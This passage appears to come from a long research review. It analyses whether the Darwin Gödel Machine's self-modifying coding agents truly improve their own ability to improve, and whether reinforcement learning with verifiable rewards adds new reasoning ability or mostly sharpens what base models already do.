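In the searches for mathematical bounds and contest programs, the loop improved solutions but did not change the search program that people had written. A self-modifying agent edits its own code, so a change that makes it better at its tasks might also make it better at finding the next change. Researchers can test this by letting the agents keep changing while the original agent makes all the edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this ablation in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and concluded that self-modification was essential. Rong He (2026) re-analyzed their public logs in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* and found that selection among hit-or-miss edits could account for the whole rise in scores.

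### How the agent edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a system built on a language model, so the DGM tests each rewrite on programming tasks instead.

The starting agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. In the main experiment its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. The loop makes 80 attempts at a new agent, each in five steps:

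1. The system draws a parent from the archive. An agent's chance is proportional to σ(10(*s* − 0.5))/(1 + *c*), where *s* is the share of tasks it solves, *c* is the number of working children it already has, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). With equal numbers of children, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth.
2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the parent's log from a task it failed and proposes one general improvement.
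3. The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. The strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 attempts, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51% of the same 200 tasks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

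The model's weights never changed, so the improvement came from the scaffold. The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. It tried again if its patch was empty or changed only test files, and it could write several patches and have a model choose among them.

### What the designers kept fixed

The agents could not change the base model, the archive, the formula for choosing parents, the benchmark or the diagnosis prompt. The designers put a good deal of advice in that prompt. They describe how the agent's code is organized, warn against loops that might never end, and ask for tools that would work on any project. They also show o1 the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task. The agents never saw these tests while solving tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorized solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes.

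Some edits on SWE-bench started from goals the designers had written in advance rather than from a diagnosed failure. Rong He describes three such goals, "solve empty patches", "solve stochasticity" and "solve context length". The system considers them in turn and assigns each with probability 1/4, but it uses the first and last only if the parent has shown the corresponding problem. A parent that qualifies for all three has a 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, chance of getting one of them, and a parent with neither problem has a 25% chance. The retry after an empty patch, which helped produce the best agent, fits the first goal, although the published code does not show which prompt led to it.

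*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that DGM and two of its successors all keep the evaluation criterion outside the loop. Its own system also searches for better evaluators, but adopts a new one only after checking it against a ground truth that the evaluators cannot influence, so people still set the final standard.

### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

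| Version | Which agent does the editing | Which agents can become parents | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | none | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | The parent | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed editor | The starting agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | Only the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent | Only the latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

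The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that both self-modification and the archive are essential for continued improvement. "Essential" is too strong for self-modification, since the run with a fixed editor still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Removing self-modification lowers the gain by 11 points and removing the archive lowers it by 27. These drops add up to 38 points, more than the full gain of 30, so they overlap. Calculating Shapley values would also require a run with a fixed editor and no archive, which the team did not do.

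The no-archive version removes selection as well as the archive, because every working child replaces its parent, however badly it scores. The greedy version restores selection in its simplest form and recovers 16.7 of the 27 points. The remaining 10.3 points are the benefit of sometimes building on agents other than the best. The ancestry of the final SWE-bench agent provides some direct evidence for that benefit, since it twice includes a child that scored below its parent.

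The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the fixed-editor and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. All three made 80 attempts, but more of the full system's children worked and went on to the expensive tests. With another $12,000, the fixed-editor run could have made roughly twice as many attempts. The extra attempts might have added little, since its progress had slowed early, but no one has reported running them.

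Chance could also explain the difference on SWE-bench, where the comparison uses one run per version. The evidence is better on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The fixed-editor version scored far lower, at 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless that version's scores vary much more from run to run.

### Did an edit repair the failure that prompted it?

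DGM's design suggests that it works by diagnosing a failure and fixing the cause. Rong He realized that the logs could be used to test this explanation, because the system chooses the failed task at random from all of the parent's failures. If the choice makes no difference, the child should be no more likely to solve the chosen task than any other task its parent failed.

Suppose a parent failed 30 tasks and its child solves three of them. If the choice of task made no difference, the chance that the chosen task is one of the three is 3/30, or 10%. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of chosen tasks we should expect the children to solve by coincidence.

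The six public runs, three on each benchmark, contain 145 edits suitable for this test. Of these, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected by chance alone. The children solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −8.2 to +2.0 points, so the runs show no sign that seeing a failure helped to repair it, and no clear sign that it hurt.

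Standard significance tests can mislead here, because each edit affects which agents and failures come later. The main test works like a series of bets. Let *y* be 1 if the child solves the chosen task and 0 if not, and let *q* be the chance of a coincidence. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that *y* will tend to exceed *q*. Each edit multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(*y* − *q*), where λ sets the size of the bet. If the choice of task makes no difference, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The gambler's final money, averaged over 20 bet sizes, was 15 cents.

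A 10-point advantage for the chosen task would probably have shown up, since a related test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage that large. Its chance of detecting a 6-point advantage was 72%.

A likely reason for the result is that o1 is prompted to propose a general improvement, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The proposal was sensible and would help with many tasks besides those three.

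The test can detect targeted repairs when they occur. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, revise its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. With the new instructions, it solved that question 51.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for other questions it had failed. But its overall accuracy fell by 19 points, largely because many revisions rewrote a line about the length and format of answers. When the original instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, the revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Repairing a particular failure is therefore not a reliable sign that the agent has improved overall.

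### Selection among edits that average zero

Whether or not the edits were aimed at particular failures, they helped little on average. In the full SWE-bench run, edits that produced a working agent raised the score by an average of only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. A typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The average change in score was −0.7 points with the fixed editor and +0.1 with no archive.

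The source of the idea for an edit made no visible difference either. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits that began with one of the designers' goals raised the score by an average of 0.34 points, and edits that began with a diagnosed failure raised it by 0.33. The effects of individual edits vary so much that this comparison could miss a difference of a point or two, but it gives no evidence that o1's diagnoses from the logs led to better edits than the designers' stock instructions.

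It is unclear whether the designers' goals reduced the specific problems they targeted. Every fully tested child with the "empty patches" goal produced fewer empty patches than its parent, and every one with the "context length" goal hit the context limit less often. But these counts leave out the children that failed, and the goal can affect how many fail. Only 18% of attempts with the "context length" goal yielded a working, fully tested child, compared with 40% of other attempts. When Rong He counted every attempt, the "empty patches" goal raised the chance of getting a working child with less of the problem by 10 percentage points and the "context length" goal raised it by 3, but either increase could be due to chance.

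To see whether selection could turn such edits into a large gain, he simulated each run with edits whose true effects average zero. Some make the agent better and others make it worse. The standard deviation of the true effects came from the logs. In the no-archive run, scores changed from parent to child with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which he treated as pure measurement noise. Removing that noise from the 7.2 points in the full run leaves √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points. The simulation also used each run's actual share of working children and DGM's own rules for choosing parents. These are the best scores from 2,000 simulations of each version:

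| Version | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulations | Actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| No archive | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

The final gain can be real even if the average edit has zero effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about one edit in six adds 6.4 points or more, and an archive that favors high scorers lets several of these edits accumulate in one line of descent. On this account, the base model supplied varied edits, the designers supplied the test and the selection rule, and the loop did the searching. The loop would deserve credit for finding a better agent, but not for improving its own ability to search.

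The simulation also shows that a single run can establish little. Both 39% and 50% are well within the simulated ranges for the full system and the fixed editor, so the 11-point difference between them on SWE-bench could come from luck in which edits appeared.

The simulation's inputs came from the real runs, so its close match with them is weaker evidence than it seems. For the no-archive version, the match is nearly guaranteed, because the simulation assumes that the agents' edits to themselves had no real effect. It is also unclear why those edits would have done nothing while edits in the full run had large effects, since both versions used the same models and prompts.

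### How much of the top score is luck

DGM scored most agents only once, so selection inflates its top score, as it did for the AIME scaffolds. Suppose 40 agents, about as many as worked in the full run, each have a true solve rate of 20%, and their scores have random noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The highest of the 40 scores would be, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best agent would appear to solve about 27% of the tasks, seven points too many.

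This is somewhat too pessimistic for DGM. The 3.3 points are the noise in the difference between a parent's score and a child's, which combines the noise in both. The noise in one score is about 3.3/√2, or 2.3 points, so the best of 40 equally good agents would be expected to score about 5 points too high. For the 26 working agents in the no-archive run, the expected excess is about 4.6 points. The run's best score in the logs was 23.3%, an apparent gain of 3.3 points, all of which may be luck.

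Noise can account for only a small part of the full system's 30-point gain. The leading agents attempted 140 more tasks after the first 60, so luck on those 60 affected less than a third of their final score.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for accepting changes. The system puts each proposed change through a separate confirmation test and divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests in a run. If the tests meet certain conditions, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a level the user sets. The rule requires more testing and rejects some real improvements. It would also reject agents that score below their parents, including two ancestors of DGM's best agent.

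### What favors self-editing

The logs contain evidence that self-editing produced more working agents, but not that it produced better edits. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when parent agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the starting agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

The trend on SWE-bench is more persuasive than the averages. Between the first and second half of the run, the success rate rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the fixed editor. Across both benchmarks, the fixed editor failed more often as the agents it worked on improved, while self-editing agents did not, and this difference is too large to attribute to chance. One plausible reason is that the starting agent can change a file only by overwriting it, which becomes riskier as the code grows, while its descendants had better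 editing tools.

A higher success rate produces more working agents to select from, about 40 in 80 attempts instead of 26. But because the starting rate was 43%, even perfect reliability would multiply the number of working agents by only 2.3. Rong He found no sign that better agents also made better edits. The gain from an edit did not increase with the parent's score, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations.

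Zhang and colleagues report that in their no-archive run, where agents also edited themselves, only 32.5% of the children worked, the same share as with the fixed editor. Self-editing therefore seems to have raised the success rate only in combination with the archive, so the two should share credit for the extra working children. Without an archive, an edit that damages the agent's ability to edit affects every later attempt, because the system cannot return to an earlier agent.

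### Transfer, and the case for recursion

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents outside the conditions in which they had evolved:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model during the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
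| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which scored 30.7%. Its improvements were real and not specific to one set of tasks. The Polyglot agent's improvements depended much more on the model. It had gained 16.5 points on Polyglot with o3-mini, but it gained little more than one point with either Claude model. These results suggest that most of what this loop found made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although the team counts them too as evidence of generality.

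Successful transfer does not show how the improvements arose. Selecting among edits whose average effect is zero also produces agents that are truly better, and their improvements should transfer too.

Li, Li and Li (2026) defend a recursive reading most explicitly, in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*. They credit people with the step from zero to one, which includes the first agent, its tools, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests and the safety measures, and the AI with the steps from one to many, in which it designs successors. They argue that if a fixed editor were enough, the fixed-editor version should have kept up with the full system, and if simple hill-climbing were enough, the greedy version should have. Neither did, so they find the results "more consistent with a recursive, population-like process".

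The argument relies on the published scores and adds no new runs. Some of those scores come from SWE-bench runs that had less than half the full system's budget. In Rong He's simulation, which Li and colleagues did not have, the full system has an advantage over the fixed editor even though the quality of edits does not improve. The two sides also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues call a design process recursive if an AI proposes changes to an AI system, test results influence which versions survive, and later rounds start from the survivors. A loop whose edits have an average effect of zero meets all of those conditions. The logs cast doubt on a stronger claim, that the system gets better at improving itself, which the definition does not require.

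The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also compares two SWE-bench agents that both tried to make file editing more precise. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. The paper presents this as evidence that the process discovers good implementations as well as good ideas. It is equally good evidence that selection matters, because the idea alone did not show which version would work.

### What the re-analysis cannot exclude

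If an edit removes a cause shared by most of the parent's failures, it helps all of them equally, so a test that compares one failure with the rest won't detect it. Rong He demonstrated this with an agent that answers questions about a shop's database. Showing the editor a different failure from the same family of questions worked as well as showing it the failure to be repaired, but showing it a failure from another family worked much less well. The feedback therefore mattered, though a comparison within the family could not detect its effect. In the DGM logs, he also looked for an advantage within the same programming language or project and found none, but shared causes need not follow those divisions. An agent can run out of context in any project, for example.

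A correct diagnosis may also not be enough to fix a task. If the task fails for two reasons and the edit fixes only one, it will still fail.

The logs also leave open the possibility that the average edit helped. The 1.1-point average gain in the full run comes from 39 edits and has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the true figure could be zero or as high as three. The estimate may also be too low, because the system tends to select parents with high scores. Some of those scores were lucky, so some children are compared with scores their parents could not have repeated. In the no-archive run, given his assumptions about noise, the small rise rules out an average gain of more than about half a point per edit, but not a smaller one. He therefore says the simulation shows that selection would be sufficient, not that it was the cause.

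All the logs come from one system that used o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may diagnose failures better. A more direct experiment would compare how well an early agent and a late agent improve the same code.

### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on DGM-H, a successor to DGM. Each DGM-H agent has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. DGM-H drops the long diagnosis prompt and gives the first meta agent only an instruction to modify any part of the code. The base model, the tasks, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents remain fixed.

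The baselines include a test of how much the older system relied on human engineering. The team ran DGM on two new kinds of task with its original prompt, and again with a prompt that people had rewritten for those tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores are medians of five runs on held-out tests:

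| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, original prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, prompt customized by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-H, fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The older system, DGM, failed with its original prompt and succeeded with a customized one, which is unsurprising because the original was written about GitHub issues and coding agents. DGM-H did at least as well as the customized DGM without any such prompt, although its lead could be due to chance. On Polyglot, DGM-H also made gains similar to DGM's without the prompt written for coding. The human contribution to the prompt was therefore nearly indispensable in DGM but replaceable in DGM-H.

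The zero scores in paper review exaggerate the gains. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its model could not judge papers. A coin toss would score about 0.5 on a yes-or-no decision, so DGM-H may have made most of its progress to 0.710 by learning to use the right format. The ablations scored zero mainly because they usually failed to find that format, which shows a weakness in the search but is little evidence of how well they could review papers.

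The experiment closest to comparing early and late editors used a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took agents from the earlier runs on paper review and robotics, and combined original and transferred parts in all four ways. They then kept the meta agent fixed for 50 iterations and measured how far the best resulting task agent had improved:

| | Original task agent | Transferred task agent |
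|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 | 0.630 |

Testing all four combinations of original and transferred agents makes the credit much easier to divide than in the DGM ablations. The transferred meta agent adds 0.62 with the original task agent and 0.53 with the transferred one, so it deserves most of the credit either way. The meta agents had acquired a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked during the earlier runs. Meta agents transferred from the customized DGM produced no improvement.

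This is better evidence that a loop improved its ability to improve than anything in the DGM logs. The skill may still be modest, because the starting agents again scored zero due to their answer format, and part of the advantage may lie in noticing and fixing that fault. When the researchers let the whole system modify itself for 200 iterations, it reached 0.610 starting from the original agent and 0.640 starting from the transferred ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The inherited editing procedure gave the loop a large head start, but it did not clearly raise the level the loop could reach.

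## Reinforcement learning on reasoning: comparing the trained model with its base

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a language model's weights, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code of an agent that used one. A program checks the model's answers and training makes the correct ones more likely, as in Absolute Zero, but most developers use problems that people collected. The base model can usually solve some of these problems before training starts, so dividing credit depends on how much of the gain comes from abilities it already had.

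Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If *r*ᵢ is an answer's reward, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a problem are wrong, they all have zero advantage and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is one reason to suspect that RLVR can only build on what the base model sometimes gets right.

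### Pass@k

Researchers test this suspicion by giving both models many tries at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a benchmark has only two problems, A and B. The numbers are invented:

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
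|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained, B unchanged | 80% | 2% | 41% | 99.7% |
| Trained, B nearly lost | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 61% |

Training nearly quadruples pass@1 in both cases. When training doesn't change how often the model solves B, pass@256 stays the same, because the base model was already almost certain to solve both problems in 256 samples. When training makes solutions to B rarer, pass@256 falls by more than a third, and the base model outperforms the trained one at nine or more samples.

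If the base model matches the trained one when both get a large number of tries *k* at each problem, the base model deserves credit for being able to find the solutions, and the loop for making them common. If the trained model solves problems that the base model fails in any practical number of tries, training has added something.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on a large scale. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a version of the 7-billion model specialized in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. They also tested models trained on code and on visual problems. The trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook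 them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples.

The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B through one training run. These are its scores on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
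|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and barely changed pass@256. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The loss of coverage therefore seems to come mainly from continuing to train on the same 2,000 problems. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) even finished slightly above the base model at 256 samples on the test set, although the choice of algorithm made little difference overall.

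Averages could hide newly solved problems, so the team also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the trained model solved 20 problems, one of which the base model had missed.

By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base at every *k*. Training can therefore extend what a small model solves, but here much of the credit goes to the stronger model and the people who built it.

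### What one success in 256 tries is worth

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries with probability 1 − 0.999^1024, or 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but the calculation shows why a correct final answer is weak evidence at large *k*.

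To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. When they removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally guess without reasoning, the curves looked similar. On code, guessing hardly works because a program must pass every test, and the base models still caught up.

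*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. In manual checks, the base model often reached right answers by flawed reasoning. This is consistent with the GSM8K check, since a model can write many bad solutions and one good one. But CoT-Pass@K relies on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, so the judge's mistakes replace lucky guesses as a source of error.

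A valid solution that appears once in 256 tries may still be useless. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. It recommends Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. With τ at 50%, the base model in the invented example scores zero and both trained versions score 50%.

The right measure depends on whether the user can check answers. AlphaEvolve can use one good program among thousands because a script identifies it. A student who asks for help with homework gets one answer, and even a majority vote over 256 samples would probably miss a solution that appears 2% of the time. The loop deserves credit for turning that rare solution into an ability the student can use.

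### Problems the base model never solves

NVIDIA's ProRL is the best-known attempt to show that RLVR can do more. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with measures to keep its answers varied, and reported that it solved problems on which its base failed. The base had already learned from a stronger model by distillation, so some of its ability came from that model.

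Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested ProRL with up to 16,384 tries per problem. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly on the first try and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 tries. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% on the first try and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 tries the base model led 40% to 30%. ProRL kept its lead on three tasks up to the largest number of tries tested. Across all benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its base never solved, and failed on 175 that its base solved.

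Some of those gains and losses must be luck, because two identical models would differ on problems they rarely solve. But luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so the large imbalance is good evidence that coverage shrank. Longer training may still have taught the model something. Of the 48 newly solved problems, 39 were outside mathematics, which suggests that RLVR can add more where the base model had less practice.

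*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. It uses a programming language invented for a factory puzzle, so no model could have seen solutions in it. Qwen3-4B solved none of the problems in one family with 128 tries each, but solved all of them after RLVR. With 100 test problems, the base model's 128 failures on each would make 12,800 failures in a row, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. That rate is too low for "sharpening" to be a good description of the improvement.

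But the model learned nothing from the usual reward, given only to programs that passed every test, because no program ever earned it. The researchers first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, which raised the rate of full solutions to somewhere below 1% after about 100 steps. They then switched to the strict reward, and after about 450 more steps with little visible progress, the model suddenly learned to solve the whole family. Neither reward worked alone. The loop found the method, but only because people had designed a reward for partial success, so this is an interaction between the loop and its designers.

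*KARL* (2026) reports gains beyond sharpening in agents that search for information over many steps. After three rounds of training, the agent's best of two tries beat the base model's best of 16. That is a big improvement, but 16 tries are too few to settle whether it goes beyond sharpening, because in Yue and colleagues' experiments the base model often overtook the trained one only after tens or hundreds of tries.

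### Rewarding answers at random

A second control trains the model in the same way but decides each reward by coin toss, so the rewards carry no information about which answers were correct. If the model improves as much as it does with the real rewards, the improvement did not require that information.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. It began at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems:

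| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also gained at least 13 points from every reward, but models from other families did not. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 7 points from its two most informative rewards. Their other results ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 11.5. In the Dual-Play loop described earlier, random rewards nearly destroyed the solver's ability, so the effect of a random reward depends on the model and the training setup.

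Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and made up the output. Its answers were right 61% of the time with code and 35% without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Encouraging the habit could not help the Llama models, which never used code, or a fine-tuned OLMo model, which almost always used code but did worse with it. Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with code, and most of its gain came from no longer using it.

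The simplest evidence for this explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, without any training, when the researchers made it begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that many RLVR papers, including this one, measure gains from a starting score that ordinary prompting would beat. An improvement that a better prompt can produce without training is a poor basis for crediting either the loop or the reward.

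### Why a coin toss can still train a model

Random rewards favor no answer on average, but the training algorithm can still favor some answers over others. GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 2% reaches that limit at 2.4%, and further reinforcement stops, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore makes training favor whatever the model already tends to do. When they switched it off, the steady gains disappeared and individual runs drifted up or down by chance.

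*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On freshly generated calculations, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found no meaningful gain from random rewards, while correct rewards still helped. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, also support this explanation. The rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

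*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its training problems do not overlap with Qwen's training data. This doesn't answer the objection, which is mainly about the test problems. A model that has memorized the test can score higher just by giving its most likely responses more often. Clipping could cause that, so the two explanations are compatible.

Neither explanation accounts for every result. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pretraining. They also trained two of these versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6, so the effect depends on what the base model has already learned.

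The researchers' most dramatic figures need more caution. One run took the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but it was the best of 16. They chose it by its accuracy on held-out problems, so correct answers influenced the choice of run even though they had been kept out of the reward. The average gain is a fairer measure of the effect of random training.

It would also be wrong to divide 21.4 by 29.1 and give the base model 74% of the credit for ordinary RLVR, because random and correct rewards can improve a score in different ways. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code first rose and then fell as its answers in plain language improved. The random-reward run shows that much of the gain on that model and test was available without correct rewards. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control, along with tests on several model families.

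### The dispute in 2026

A February 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still describes an open debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning or makes it better at selecting reasoning the base model can already produce. Later work has divided the improvement more finely.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 trained models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished (reliability), and solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight tries (reach). Yang subtracts problems lost in the same way from reach.

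This split is exact, but it still depends on a convention. Suppose, ignoring reach, that training raises the share of answers that are finished from 50% to 90%, and the share of finished answers that are right from 60% to 70%. The score rises from 30% to 63%. Yang's formula applies the new accuracy to the extra finished answers, so it attributes 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 points, to finishing and 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 points, to reliability. Applying the old accuracy instead would attribute 24 points to finishing and 9 to reliability.

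For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model nearly always finished within the limit used in training. On physics problems, these 16 gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing, while the other four gained an average of 0.2 from reliability and 7.8 from finishing. Much of the finishing gain was available without training. On problems where the trained models led at a limit of 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when allowed 64,000. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any set of problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and after more sampling and a closer reading, that result held for only five. These findings support the sharpening view, though the starting models had mostly learned from stronger models already and had less left to gain.

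"Sharpening" can also mean, more exactly, that training only makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with power sampling, which draws answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. On MATH-500 it raised the scores of three base models by 2 to 4 points, far less than RLVR did. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, but it also left more answers unfinished, so a problem with the sampler may explain that result.

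The team then let Qwen3-4B-Base write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised the base model's score to 13.2%. RLVR had led the trained model to make a few decisions that the base model would not normally make, and the base model could do the rest. The 4% is not the loop's share of the credit, because each substituted token affects everything the base model writes after it.

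Researchers also disagree about whether coverage must shrink. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small OLMo model through training and found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with an OLMo model of the same size, which gained 83 problems and lost 104. If each of those 187 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, an imbalance at least that large would occur about one time in seven. Neither result shows convincingly which way coverage moved.

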